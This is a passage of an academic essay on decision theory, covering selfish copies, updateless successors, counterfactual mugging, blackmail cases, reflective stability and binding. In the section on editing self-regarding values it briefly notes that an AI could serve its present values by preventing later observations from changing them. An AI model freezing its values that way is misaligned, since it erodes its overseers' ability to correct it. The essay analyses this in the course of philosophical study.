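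To separate the two kinds of selfishness, Armstrong calls the possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads, only one of them exists, and it is equally likely to be either. On tails, both exist. If Beauty identifies herself physically, she places no value on a heads world containing only Snow White. Buying at price x is worth ¼ × (−x) + ¼ × 0 + ½ × (1 − x) to her, which is positive when x is below 2/3. If she identifies herself psychologically, she cares about whichever of them exists on heads, but only about herself on tails. Buying is then worth ½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x), which is positive when x is below 1/2. Snow White's calculation has the same form, so neither needs to know which of them she is.

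These calculations assume that the copies all buy or all refuse. If their preferences agree, Armstrong can justify this by supposing that an earlier self commits them to the best policy. For copies with no earlier self, he adds the principle that how a problem came about is irrelevant. Selfish copies want different outcomes, so for them he needs the further principle that agents should choose alike in any two problems with the same possible joint choices and payoffs. He accepts that a causal decision theorist could object that this brings in evidential reasoning. He replies that any agent would want others to follow the principle, so selfish agents can think of it as a deal. A copy that follows causal decision theory might welcome this deal and still break it, because whatever the other copy does, it gains 1 by refusing to pay.

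The full theory replaces exact similarity with what Armstrong calls a self-confirming linking, a belief that rules out some joint choices and comes true if both agents hold it. If Left and Right both believe they will choose alike, both pay, and the belief is true. If they both believe they will choose differently, each expects to get 3 by refusing and to lose 1 by paying, so both refuse and the belief is false. An agent that follows the theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do the same.

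This lets non-identical agents cooperate, but they may then disagree about how to share the gains. Armstrong says the theory is incomplete without an agreed way to divide the gains, and he does not claim that it is the ideal decision theory.

The theory treats the dispute between thirders and halvers as one about the agent's values. In the red-jacket bet, someone who identifies herself physically should refuse when C is below 9. Someone who identifies psychologically with whoever wears the only jacket if the coin lands heads should accept at any C above 0, as the selfish double halver does. The physical reading seems more natural here, because the ten people existed before the toss and nine of them get nothing if the coin lands heads.

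Armstrong's treatment of the philosopher who bets on the more populous universe also depends on this choice. He says a selfish philosopher should bet at even odds, while one who cares about everyone's total welfare should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one. But the even odds follow only if the philosopher is psychologically selfish. By Armstrong's own classification, a physically selfish philosopher should bet the same way as one who cares about total welfare.

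### Editing self-regarding values

The original in the duplication example would prefer its successors to be less selfish. Wei Dai's essay *Where do selfish values come from?* considers how to design a selfish agent and whether it would keep its values. The essay describes three designs, which behave differently when someone copies the agent.

An agent could value only what it perceives, like AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent. Its copies would be rivals from the start. Alternatively, its designers could give it a fixed description of the individual it should care about. Both copies would fit that description, and so would care about each other, unless it included something that only one of them had. Or the agent could start by caring about everyone and, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who hadn't observed the same thing. Left and Right would then care about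 each other only while their observations matched. Until then they would pay even under CDT, and they would stop paying once they learned which was which.

Dai points out that agents whose values depend on their perceptions or observations are not reflectively stable. When asked for $100 after a coin lands tails, both kinds refuse, although before the toss they would have wanted to be disposed to pay. An AI whose concern narrows with each observation could serve its present values better by preventing later observations from changing them.

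If the agent freezes its values before the duplication, each copy will still care about both. But if Left waits until it knows that it is Left, it will freeze its values when it cares only about Left. As a CDT agent, it would by then expect only to lose 1 by becoming the kind of agent that pays Right.

A selfish agent's preferences can change in this way even when no copy can help another. Suppose the machine creates one person in Room 1 on heads, and one in each of Rooms 1 and 2 on tails. A psychologically selfish person will learn her room number and can then pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads. Before learning the number, she values a plan to buy if she is in Room 1 at ½ × 0.40 − ½ × ½ × 0.60 = 0.05, because on tails there is only a ½ chance that she is in Room 1 and loses the 0.60. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, she counts the whole loss on tails. If she still weights the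 two worlds equally, buying is now worth ½ × 0.40 − ½ × 0.60 = −0.10, so she refuses.

A comment under Dai's essay gives an example in which evidential reasoning can't make up for selfish values. After an egoist is copied, one copy can take one unit of pleasure for itself or give two units to the other. Before the copying, the egoist wants that copy to give. But the other copy has no choice to make, so even a selfish EDT copy takes the one unit. The original could bind its successors to give in this case, but changing their values would also cover cases it had not foreseen. Dai recommends removing self-regarding values as well as becoming updateless in his comment on DiGiovanni's essay about agents that would rather not fix a policy.

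The value of this edit depends on what it means for the original to care selfishly about its successors. In the duplication example, it could mean several things.

| Whose payoffs the original counts | Instructions it would give | Value to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Both successors', added together | Both pay | 4 |
| Both successors', averaged | Both pay | 2 |
| Left's only | Left refuses and Right pays | 3 |
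| Neither's | None | 0 |

Averaging fits the view that the original will become one of the two copies and has an equal chance of being either. DiGiovanni leans towards a view of this kind. He expects that if someone copied him, he would experience what happened to only one copy, and he accepts that it might be arbitrary which one. He also thinks it reasonable to say that a person and any future self are different people. On this second view, a strictly selfish original would have no reason to bind or edit its successors.

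Adding the copies' payoffs and averaging them lead to the same instructions here because there are always two copies. If a coin decides how many copies there will be, the instructions can differ, as they do for Armstrong's coupon. An original that adds would want selfish EDT successors to be thirders, and one that averages would want them to be double halvers.

Armstrong doubts that selfishness is a stable concept, and expects that agents who can redefine it will have a motive to do so. He would infer a useful idea of identity from an agent's preferences instead of first settling which successor is really the original. But his claim about motive applies more clearly to an agent about to be copied than to a CDT copy that already knows which copy it is.

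Dai thinks people may judge such an edit differently from an AI that evaluates its decision theory by that same theory. A person might conclude that her values should never have narrowed in response to what she observed, and try to restore her earlier values instead of freezing her current ones. If she restored the values she had before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish. Dai leaves open whether people should freeze their values, rewind them, or keep making decisions in a way they can't fully justify.

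## What the rewritten agent does and which prior it keeps

Dai's question about freezing or rewinding values also arises for beliefs. If an agent rewrites itself to be updateless, its successor needs a fixed prior, and the obvious choice is the agent's beliefs at the time of the edit. The successor's behaviour therefore depends on when the agent makes the edit as well as on the agent's old rules.

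### Paying after the coin has landed

Counterfactual mugging is the usual name for the offer in which an agent is asked for $100 if a coin lands tails and receives $10,000 if it lands heads, provided it would have paid on tails. It comes from Vladimir Nesov's 2009 post *Counterfactual Mugging*, where a perfect predictor called Omega makes the offer. Before the toss, both matched pairs would commit to paying, since doing so is worth $4,950 on average.

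For a CDT thirder, this holds only if Omega has not yet made its prediction. Once the agent sees that the coin landed tails, thirding and double halving both give heads a credence of 0, so the agent refuses with either pair. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (*Understanding Trust*, 2025) reach the same conclusion for CDT and EDT in a version with $10 and $100.

A successor therefore pays if the agent writes it before the toss, but not for that toss if the agent has already seen tails. In the second case, the agent can keep its $100 and still write a successor that pays in future games.

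Nesov set up the problem to rule out commitments. The agent first hears of the game when Omega announces that the coin has landed tails, and it will never meet Omega again. DiGiovanni mentions the view that an agent should pay if it could have committed itself beforehand, but not if it was "born into" the problem. He defends a similar view about Beauty's bets.

### A simulation in the other branch

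An agent with either pair of rules refuses because it is certain that the coin landed tails. Suppose instead that when the coin lands heads, Omega simulates the agent and shows the simulation a coin that has landed tails. An agent that sees tails can no longer be sure how the coin landed, since it may be the simulation.

Each result of the toss now produces one agent that sees tails, so a thirder has a credence of 1/2 that it is the simulation. Paying causes Omega to hand over $10,000 if the agent is the simulation and costs $100 if it is real. Under CDT, paying is therefore worth $4,950 more than refusing, and the agent pays without having bound itself. A double halver has the same credences and also pays, under either decision theory.

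The blog post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* makes this argument with a prize of $1,000,000, so paying is worth $499,950 more than refusing. It assumes that the simulated agent wants the real one to have the money, and concedes that this may be a weak point. It also argues that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a reliable simulator, because an agent could otherwise base its choice on a process the predictor had failed to model. Neal's statistical predictors are a counterexample if they count as reliable. With such a predictor, a CDT thirder that has seen tails still refuses to pay, unless it uses Cooper and colleagues' GGT method and gives some credence to being the part of the predictor that forecasts its choice.

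A simulation can also lead a CDT thirder to accept a bad offer. Suppose Omega asks for $101 on tails. On heads, it runs two simulations of the agent and pays $100 if both agree to pay. Always paying loses $0.50 on average. But a thirder that expects to pay has a credence of 2/3 in being one of the simulations, and believes the other will pay. It values paying at 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33, so it keeps paying. Refusing is also ratifiable, and an updateless agent would refuse.

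The post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* states the general relation, the earlier theorem for programs without memory. UDT is updateless decision theory, and SIA is another name for thirding. An agent that becomes updateless in such an environment becomes able to select the best of the policies it could already accept.

### The successor of a CDT agent

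Without simulations, it matters more when the agent rewrites itself. Soares and Fallenstein describe the successor that a CDT agent would choose at a time t, which from then on does whatever would have been best according to the causal relations as they stood at t. This successor does well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins after t but still does badly in those that began earlier.

They illustrate the second half of this with a case they call retro blackmail. A researcher has a copy of an agent's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He dislikes risk, so he releases it only if he is confident, from studying the code, that the agent will pay. After he gets the code but before he decides, the agent has a chance to edit itself, and he takes this into account.

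The agent would do best to edit itself to refuse to pay, because the researcher would foresee the edit from the original code and would not release the virus. But a CDT agent reasons that the edit can't affect a forecast based on its original code. The edit gains nothing if the researcher is not going to release the virus, and if he is, a successor that refuses will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. The agent therefore leaves itself unedited and pays when the virus arrives. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain of being blackmailed might pay $49 million to avoid the edit.

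If the researcher works from the agent's original code, an earlier edit would not help, because all of the agent's decisions come too late to causally affect his forecast, even those it made before he obtained the code. In the ordinary version of the blackmail, he reads the code as it stands when he takes it. A CDT agent that expects this will edit itself first, and he will then not blackmail it.

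A CDT agent can escape retro blackmail if its credence that it is the researcher's simulation is high enough. Suppose the researcher makes his forecast by running the original code once, including its decision about the edit, and the simulation cares about the real agent's losses. A thirder then has credence 1/2 that it is the simulation. If it expects its other instance to leave itself unedited, making the edit saves $100 million if it is the simulation and loses $50 million if it is real. The edit is worth $25 million on average, so the agent makes it, as it would at any credence above 1/3. This calculation is not in Soares and Fallenstein's paper, where the agent treats the copy's choice as independent of its own.

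An agent can also avoid retro blackmail if its programmers make it updateless from the start, but not every updateless rule works. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an updateless version of CDT would still pay, because it compares policies by their causal effects and the original code already exists. UDT instead supposes that every instance of an algorithm gives the same output, so an agent using it reasons that if it makes the edit, the instance in the researcher's forecast makes it too. Soares and Fallenstein note that nobody has yet found a satisfactory formal account of what would follow if an algorithm gave a different output.

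### The successor of an EDT agent

An EDT agent faced with retro blackmail makes the edit as long as the virus has not yet appeared, regardless of when the researcher obtained the code. It takes the edit as evidence that the researcher has forecast a refusal, and expects to lose nothing. Its successor's behaviour depends on what the agent has learned by the time of the edit.

Evidential blackmail, another case from Soares and Fallenstein, shows why this matters. An agent has a credence of 0.4% that a scandal will cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. He sends the agent a message asking for $100 million if either there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would not. The message explains all this.

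Once the message arrives, an EDT agent pays, because paying means there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while refusing means there is one and it loses $150 million. A CDT agent refuses, because paying cannot prevent a scandal.

Before any message comes, the EDT agent can compare the two policies. If it is disposed to pay, it loses an average of 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, or $100.2 million. If it is disposed to refuse, it loses an average of 0.004 × $150 million, or $0.6 million. It would therefore give up almost $99.6 million to bind itself in advance to refuse. DiGiovanni mentions this option when he defends EDT's verdict in the same problem, which he calls XOR blackmail.

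The table below compares the two successors, assuming that nobody runs a simulation and that the EDT agent treats its edit as evidence about the prediction.

| When the agent edits itself | Best policy in advance | Successor of CDT with thirding | Successor of EDT with double halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging, before the prediction and the toss | Pay | Pays | Pays |
| Counterfactual mugging, after the prediction but before the toss | Pay | Refuses | Pays |
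| Counterfactual mugging, after seeing tails | Pay | Refuses | Refuses |
| Retro blackmail, before the virus appears | Refuse | Pays | Refuses |
| Evidential blackmail, before any message | Refuse | Refuses | Refuses |
| Evidential blackmail, after the message | Refuse | Refuses | Pays |

### The credence that gets frozen

An updateless successor no longer needs a rule for self-locating credence. It compares whole policies using a fixed prior, so it never has to work out which awakening it is in. But the agent that wrote it may already have used such a rule, in which case the resulting credences become part of that prior.

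Beauty's ticket shows how much this can matter. It costs x and pays 1 if the coin landed tails. The calculations that follow are not from the literature. If Beauty makes herself updateless on Sunday, her prior gives tails 1/2, and her successor buys at any price up to the break-even price of 2/3.

Now suppose that she is a thirder and makes the edit after waking. Her credence in tails has moved to 2/3, and she installs this as the successor's prior. The successor then chooses one policy for all awakenings, which it values at

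1/3 × (−x) + 2/3 × 2(1 − x) = 4/3 − 5x/3.

It buys at any price up to 4/5, so it accepts some tickets that lose money on average.

The successor counts the second awakening twice, as an EDT thirder does. If Beauty was a CDT thirder before the edit, she has kept her credence but changed how she counts tickets, so her credence and decision rule no longer match.

She can avoid the mistake while awake if she knows how the experiment works. If she divides her credence in each result by the number of awakenings it leads to, she gets 1/3 for heads and 1/3 for tails, which restores Sunday's even odds. Or she can install the policy of buying below 2/3 without setting a prior, a policy she already approves of as a CDT thirder.

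A double halver who edits herself on waking has no such problem, because her credence in tails is still 1/2. But she can go wrong if she waits longer. Suppose a separate coin at each awakening decides whether the room is red or blue. When she sees red, her credence in tails rises to 3/5. If she freezes that credence and her successor chooses one policy for rooms of both colours, the successor values buying at price x as 3/5 × 2(1 − x) − 2/5 × x, and so buys at any price up to 3/4.

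| When Beauty freezes her prior | Frozen credence in tails | Successor's highest price |
|---|---|---|
| On Sunday | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| On waking, as a double halver | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| On seeing a red room, as a double halver | 3/5 | 3/4 |
| On waking, as a thirder | 2/3 | 4/5 |

The double halver's successor would get the right answer if it applied the frozen credence only to red rooms. If the coin landed tails and at least one room is red, the average number of red rooms is 4/3. Buying at price x in red rooms is then worth 3/5 × 4/3 × (1 − x) − 2/5 × x, which is positive when x is below 2/3.

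### Which prior to keep

DiGiovanni thinks an agent should become updateless "with respect to the prior you have at the time of the modification". Until then, it can keep updating on evidence about its own position. Wei Dai raises two difficulties in the comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*.

Agents that foresee a conflict with their later selves have a reason to rewrite themselves early so that they stop updating on their position. Dai expects that most "agent-moments" in the universe will descend from agents that did so, and that almost none of them will still update this way. He finds it strange that a correct way of forming beliefs should be so rare, though he allows that this may not be a problem if such updating is right only for agents with self-regarding values. DiGiovanni replies that those agents don't update because their predecessors committed them not to, and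 that no predecessor did this to him.

His other difficulty is a regress. Someone unsure about becoming updateless might put off the decision and resolve that, if they ever make the change, they will use today's prior and not the one they have by then. When the day comes, they could reflect that they would have made the same resolution at fifteen if they had known about the idea, and that it was only an accident that they hadn't. They could then adopt the prior they had at fifteen, and the same reasoning might take them back further still.

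DiGiovanni answers that he would be correcting a mistake only from the standpoint of a hypothetical predecessor who had to choose between plans before knowing who he was, and not from his own. Showing that he is making a mistake now would require showing that his evidence never justified the update. He also doubts that reverting would let him keep cooperating with others who once had the same evidence, because by the time he reverts, his decision may be much weaker evidence about theirs.

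This answer works well for an agent with a definite decision rule, because the agent can evaluate going back to an earlier prior like any other act. An agent with a matched pair that has just seen tails calculates that reverting to its prior from before the toss would cost it $100, so the regress doesn't start. Dai agrees that the answer would be obvious for an agent that ran a decision theory, but he worries about people, who are guided by philosophical ideas and might be persuaded by an argument for going back.

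Another commenter opposes fixing any prior permanently, since a later self will know more, and asks whether DiGiovanni would have wanted his ten-year-old self to be able to do that. *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes a compromise for agents that haven't thought of some possibilities. When such an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it revises its prior to include that possibility and uses the revised prior to reconsider its commitments. The proposal responds to the risk that an early AI, racing to commit before others do, will settle on a policy while unaware of too many possibilities.

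An agent that keeps an old prior can still respond to new evidence, because its policy can prescribe different acts for different evidence. Demski and colleagues show this with a variant of counterfactual mugging that uses a biased coin. Every bias is equally likely, and Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses first. If the coin then lands on one side, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands on the other, Omega pays the agent $100 if it would have paid the $10.

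In the first version, Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing the particular practice tosses it saw. An updateless agent then uses the tosses to estimate the coin's bias, and pays if the probability of being asked is below 10/11. In the second version, the chance of receiving the $100 is the total probability that the agent would pay, across all the practice tosses it might have seen. The agent then pays regardless of which tosses it saw, as if the coin were fair.

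This is because the prior expected utility divides into branches, one for each observation. If the agent's choice after one observation doesn't change how likely or valuable the other branches are, the agent does best to choose as if it had updated on that observation. So if a newer belief comes from an older prior by ordinary conditioning, going back to the older prior changes the agent's choices only when other branches depend on them. Beauty's move from 1/2 to 2/3 is not ordinary conditioning on a fact she might have failed to learn, so freezing her prior changes what she will pay even for a simple ticket.

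The argument for an old prior also assumes that the prior was reasonable. An agent with limited computing power has to discover the consequences of its beliefs gradually. Demski and colleagues consider logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or refuted. Its early probabilities can be almost anything. An agent that committed to them would be bound by arbitrary judgements that its later calculations might show to be bad. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to act as if it had updated on its calculations whenever that is an advantage, but they have not found a way to guarantee this.

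### Whether the successor would keep itself

Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time. Reflective stability is the same idea applied to a rule. They prove several results about updateless agents and present these results as mathematical sketches.

In this model, a policy gives an action for each observation. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force the policy to give particular actions for particular observations. Every policy with such actions has an effective version that behaves the same way without modifying itself.

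The simplest result concerns UDT 1.1, under which an agent uses a fixed prior to choose its whole policy at once. The result assumes that the environment is fair, meaning that policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. Any self-modifying policy then has the same expected utility as the policy that produces the same effective behaviour without modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

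Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in a single calculation, so no earlier self has to trust a later one. They want results that satisfy what they call the Vingean principle, which allows for an agent that can't predict exactly what its later self will do.

UDT 1.0, an earlier rule from Dai, uses the fixed prior but chooses the response to one observation at a time. An agent that follows it can fail to coordinate its choices when it can tell them apart, like the Beauty who settles on B in rooms of different colours. Such an agent could gain by rewriting itself to follow UDT 1.1.

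The agent has no motive to modify itself if we assume that these failures don't occur. Demski and colleagues first suppose that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good. This assumption and fairness are enough to show that the agent has no motive to modify itself. But they object that the agent then trusts itself only because the assumption guarantees that its choices are good. Their main theorem replaces this assumption with five more detailed ones.

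| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each modification changes the response to one other observation and does not force a further modification |
| Fine-grained fairness | Modifying a response is worth the same as already having that response and only appearing to modify it |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects to do at least as well by leaving its other response to an exact search for the best pair as by fixing the best pair itself |
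| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the best response to another observation is the same whether it judges that response alone or together with its present action |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions this will produce |

Given these, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. By forcing a later response, it could get at most the value of the best pair of actions. It expects to get at least that much by acting well now and leaving the later response to its own rule.

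Demski and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes severe limits on self-modification and requires the agent to reason about its own expectations in ways that raise technical problems. They compare faith in joint argmax to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is, and consider this almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

None of these results depends on the agent having a good prior. The proof for UDT 1.1 only compares policies that behave the same way, so it works for any fixed method of valuing policies. The successor of a CDT agent can therefore keep giving in to retro blackmail and see no gain in changing. Similarly, the Beauty who woke as a thirder, froze her credence and now buys tickets at 0.75 would refuse a free offer to restore her Sunday prior, because buying at every awakening is worth about 0.08 per experiment by her frozen prior.

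## Does an incentive to bind oneself count against the pair?

The Beauty who froze her waking credence pays too much for tickets and sees no reason to change, so a stable rule can still be a bad one. Many writers nevertheless take instability as a sign that a rule is wrong. Their argument has two premises:

1. An agent that uses this rule would replace it if it could.
2. A correct rule would not recommend its own replacement.
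3. Therefore this rule is not correct.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this kind of complaint against CDT and calls the property it lacks reflective consistency. The wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory* calls both CDT and EDT dynamically inconsistent because of counterfactual mugging.

### Would the agent replace its rule?

An agent can want to bind itself without wanting a new rule. Suppose an EDT thirder expects to meet Briggs's bookie. She would pay $4.85 to block the bets he offers when she wakes, but she may still want to keep EDT and thirding for everything else. To show that she would replace them, we must also assume that she can't foresee every bad bet, so that only a general change would protect her.

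Whether a CDT thirder wants to bind herself also depends on what she expects to do. In the A/B game, she would pay to bind herself if she expects to press B, but not if she expects to press A. Her rules are the same in both cases, so her wish to bind herself can't be evidence about the rules alone.

Some agents would prefer another rule for reasons unrelated to the merits of their own. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, gives three examples. A woman knows that a coin landed heads and that she will forget this before she can bet on it, so she would rather be someone who always bets on heads. A second agent values everyone's happiness now but expects to value only money later. An alcoholic would most like to go to a bar and not drink, but under EDT she should stay at home because she expects to drink if she goes. Meacham therefore applies the test only to agents who expect to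 update by conditionalization (the standard Bayesian rule for learning), expect to keep their values, and are almost certain they will follow their decision rule.

A thirder in Beauty's position doesn't meet the first of these conditions. On Sunday her credence in heads is 1/2, and she is certain that it will be 1/3 when she wakes. Conditionalization never produces a shift that the agent can foresee with certainty. An EDT thirder could therefore claim that her Dutch book falls outside the test. But unlike the woman who forgets the coin, she can't call her later credences faulty, because they are correct by her own rule.

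CDT and EDT can fail the test even when all three conditions hold. EDT fails in the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, because the agent takes both and so usually finds only $1,000. Meacham's example of CDT failing involves infinitely many choices.

### Eve and the apple

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne call the example Satan's Apple in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003). In Meacham's version, Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, speeding up so that he makes infinitely many offers within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden, which is worth 10 to her.

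One more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. So whatever Eve does about the other pieces, she gains by taking the one in front of her, and under CDT she takes them all. She ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She could have had 0 by refusing every piece, or almost 1 by stopping after a large finite number.

Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve should take each piece if she is sure that doing so won't influence her later choices. They compare her to an infinite group of advisers in separate cubicles, who each want the best for her and are each responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others recommend, so he should recommend taking piece 37. Eve can leave Eden even though every adviser reasoned well. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational. They reject the idea that her sequence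 of choices could be irrational when no single choice is, because people only face one decision at a time.

An ordinary plan would not help Eve, because if she plans to stop after a million pieces, she still gains by taking the next one. Even a binding has to be very reliable. Jamie Dreier pointed out that if she had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece despite the binding, she would almost surely take infinitely many.

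Beauty is in a better position in the A/B game than Eve is, because Beauty's best policy is ratifiable and she only needs a plan she trusts. Eve has no best policy, since she can always improve on any stopping point by taking one more piece.

Arntzenius and colleagues discuss another case, closer to Beauty's. Fred must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions, and he wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time. He says "0" every time and wins nothing. Arntzenius and colleagues think he acted irrationally only if he could have formed an intention at the start to say "1" and didn't. By the same standard, a CDT thirder who presses B has made a mistake if she could have planned on Sunday to press A. If she couldn't have, she was merely unlucky in what she expected of herself.

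### Meacham's reply

Meacham calls the principle behind this defence the Binding Principle. If a decision theory gives bad results only for agents who can't bind themselves, those results don't count against the theory.

Meacham argues that a theory can't be defended by saying that Eve would have been fine in another situation. He compares this defence with a similar one about randomising. Death has predicted which city a man will visit tomorrow and will be waiting there. Whichever city the man decides to visit, the other looks better according to CDT. If he could toss a coin that Death can't predict, he would have an even chance of surviving. But the extra option makes this a different problem, and its solution doesn't show what he should do without the coin.

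The same reply applies to CDT thirders who do badly in *Three Awakenings* because they can't randomise independently. On Meacham's view, it is no excuse that they would have done better if they could.

He does accept a weaker principle. A bad result doesn't count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. So the dispute turns on whether some rule would protect agents who have never bound themselves, and Meacham constructs one. It evaluates a comprehensive strategy S, which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, by

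Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w),

where the sum runs over possible worlds w. Here iu(w) is the agent's initial utility for w, and ic(w : S) is its initial credence in w given that it follows S, in either an evidential or a causal sense. The agent then performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to its present problem. Meacham calls this committal decision theory in the 2009 draft, but it is better known as cohesive decision theory.

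If Beauty's initial credence in heads is 1/2 and she follows the evidential version, she buys tickets at any price below 2/3 and presses A in the A/B game, whether she is a thirder or a halver. She doesn't need a prior plan or much willpower to do so. This distinguishes the theory from resolute choice, the view of Edward McClennen and, in a related form, David Gauthier. They hold that an agent that has rationally adopted a plan can have reason to carry it out even when departing from it looks better at the time of action. Resolute choice therefore helps a Beauty who planned on Sunday, but not an agent created on Monday, which has adopted no plan.

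Meacham admits that his theory has odd consequences. An agent that can see $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other leaves the $1,000 behind. An alcoholic goes to the bar because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she will probably drink. Meacham replies that the objection that people should act on their current credences assumes the standard theory is right, but his opponents can reply that his appeal to initial credences assumes his own theory is right. His theory therefore shows that a rule can avoid these losses without the agent binding itself, but not that the rule is correct.

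The Binding Principle would also help EDT more than CDT. Meacham takes an example from Arntzenius in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games. A bet on them wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether he will win it. An EDT bettor backs the Red Sox whatever he is told, because that bet pays more if he will win and loses less if he will lose. Over the ten games he loses $7 on average, while a CDT bettor backs the Yankees and gains $7 on average.

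An EDT bettor who could bind himself in advance would back the Yankees too. But in the gene-based version of Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent ends up poorer than an EDT agent, no binding helps it, and it sees no reason to change. So the complaint that CDT agents end up poor is separate from the argument from instability, and a CDT thirder can be vulnerable to one but not the other.

### One decision at a time

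Arntzenius and colleagues say little about why sequences of choices can't be irrational. Hedden (2012) defends this more fully in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*. He argues that what someone rationally ought to do depends only on her present beliefs and desires, and must be something she can do and believes she can do. Only her present decisions meet these conditions. Beauty can decide now to press A, but she can't decide to press A on two different days and carry that out in one moment. The view is called time-slice rationality because it applies the standards of rationality to a person at one time, not to a whole life.

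Hedden calls a sequence of acts tragic if at every point the agent would have preferred a different sequence. Someone might prefer apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple, and pay 10 cents for each exchange. After three exchanges she has the pie she started with and is 30 cents poorer. Hedden thinks this loss doesn't by itself show that her preferences are irrational. He says the same about Dutch books that offer bets at different times.

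Hedden's view protects CDT with thirding from the argument from instability, but it also protects the mismatched pairs, because their losses come from bets at different times too. Anyone who accepts this view and still prefers the matched pairs therefore needs a reason other than that they avoid such losses.

Time-slice rationality still allows criticism of what Beauty does on Sunday. She can decide then to bind herself, and if doing so is clearly worthwhile, she makes a mistake by not doing it. Hedden's discussion of procrastination suggests how to judge her later choice. Someone with good evidence that she would put off a task can rationally decline it, even though accepting it and doing the work would have been better. Likewise, a Beauty with good evidence that she abandons her plans can rationally press B.

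In an essay that builds on Hedden's view, DiGiovanni treats earlier and later selves as two decision-makers who mostly share their values but have different evidence. The later self has to consider the earlier one only as it would any other agent it might need to coordinate with. Suppose someone intends to take one box and then sees $1,000,000 in it and $1,000 in the other. Leaving the $1,000 behind can't make it more likely that the first box is full. A defender of updatelessness may say that the policy of taking one box makes the most money. DiGiovanni replies that this is true only from the standpoint of someone who doesn't yet know what is in the boxes, and the person looking at them already knows.

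One objection is that people often carry out their intentions even when they don't feel like it. DiGiovanni answers that the earlier decision usually changes what the later self wants. A person who has worked up the will to go to the gym finds it easier to exercise than to go home, and one who has promised to keep a secret would feel guilty about telling it. An intention to leave $1,000 in a transparent box doesn't change what the later self wants in this way.

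Joe Carlsmith raises a related question about a hitchhiker whom a driver will rescue from the desert only if the driver predicts that he will pay on reaching the city. In his place, Carlsmith would be willing to rig a bomb to blow off his own arm if he didn't pay, so he wonders why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni imagines that the driver instead meets the hitchhiker's mother in the city and demands that she burn $5. She cares as much about her son's life as he does, but he is already safe and nothing bad will happen if she refuses. DiGiovanni thinks the hitchhiker in the city has no more reason to pay than she has to burn the money.

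His argument works best when the two selves disagree because they have different evidence. An EDT thirder offered a ticket at 0.75 disagrees with her Sunday self in this way, since she now thinks the ticket is worth buying. In the A/B game, the two selves agree, because Beauty ranks pressing A twice above pressing B twice both on Sunday and when she wakes. She only needs to coordinate with her other awakening, and a remembered plan lets her do this, as an agreement would for two people. Following the plan serves her present aims.

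In *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, Easwaran and Stern take a position between Hedden and his opponents. They start from David Christensen's point that groups also do badly when their members' credences don't fit together, yet people are under no general pressure to match one another's credences. Easwaran and Stern agree that a person is under no general pressure to be coherent over time either, but argue that there is such pressure in particular cases. Beauty's awakenings may be such a case, because she faces the same bookie at each one and her winnings are pooled.

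### Plans that CDT can choose and plans it can carry out

Schwarz gives an example in which a CDT agent would do worse by binding itself. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, he discusses Newcomb Insurance, a problem by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, and a second post adds a coin to it. An opaque box holds $100 if a predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. A transparent box is empty. The agent can take one box, take both, or let a fair coin decide. The predictor foresees this choice perfectly but can't foresee how the coin will land. The agent then bets on whether the predictor was right about how many boxes it would take. A bet that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

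Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, distinguishes plans that an agent could rationally choose as a whole from plans that it could rationally carry out one act at a time. Taking one box and betting that the predictor was right pays $125. But an agent that settled on this plan would believe the opaque box was full, and would then expect $175 from taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong. Under CDT, the only plan the agent can settle on is to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong. That pays $125 if the opaque box is full and $25 if it is empty, for an average of $75.

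If the agent makes the two choices separately, it knows that it will later bet on a correct prediction. An agent that expects to take one box then gets $125 by doing so and would get only $25 by taking both, so it can settle on one box and collect the $125. Schwarz concludes that the agent should not bind its later choice, even if it can. An agent that can choose the whole plan gets worse boxes from the predictor, because it can't rationally intend to take only one box.

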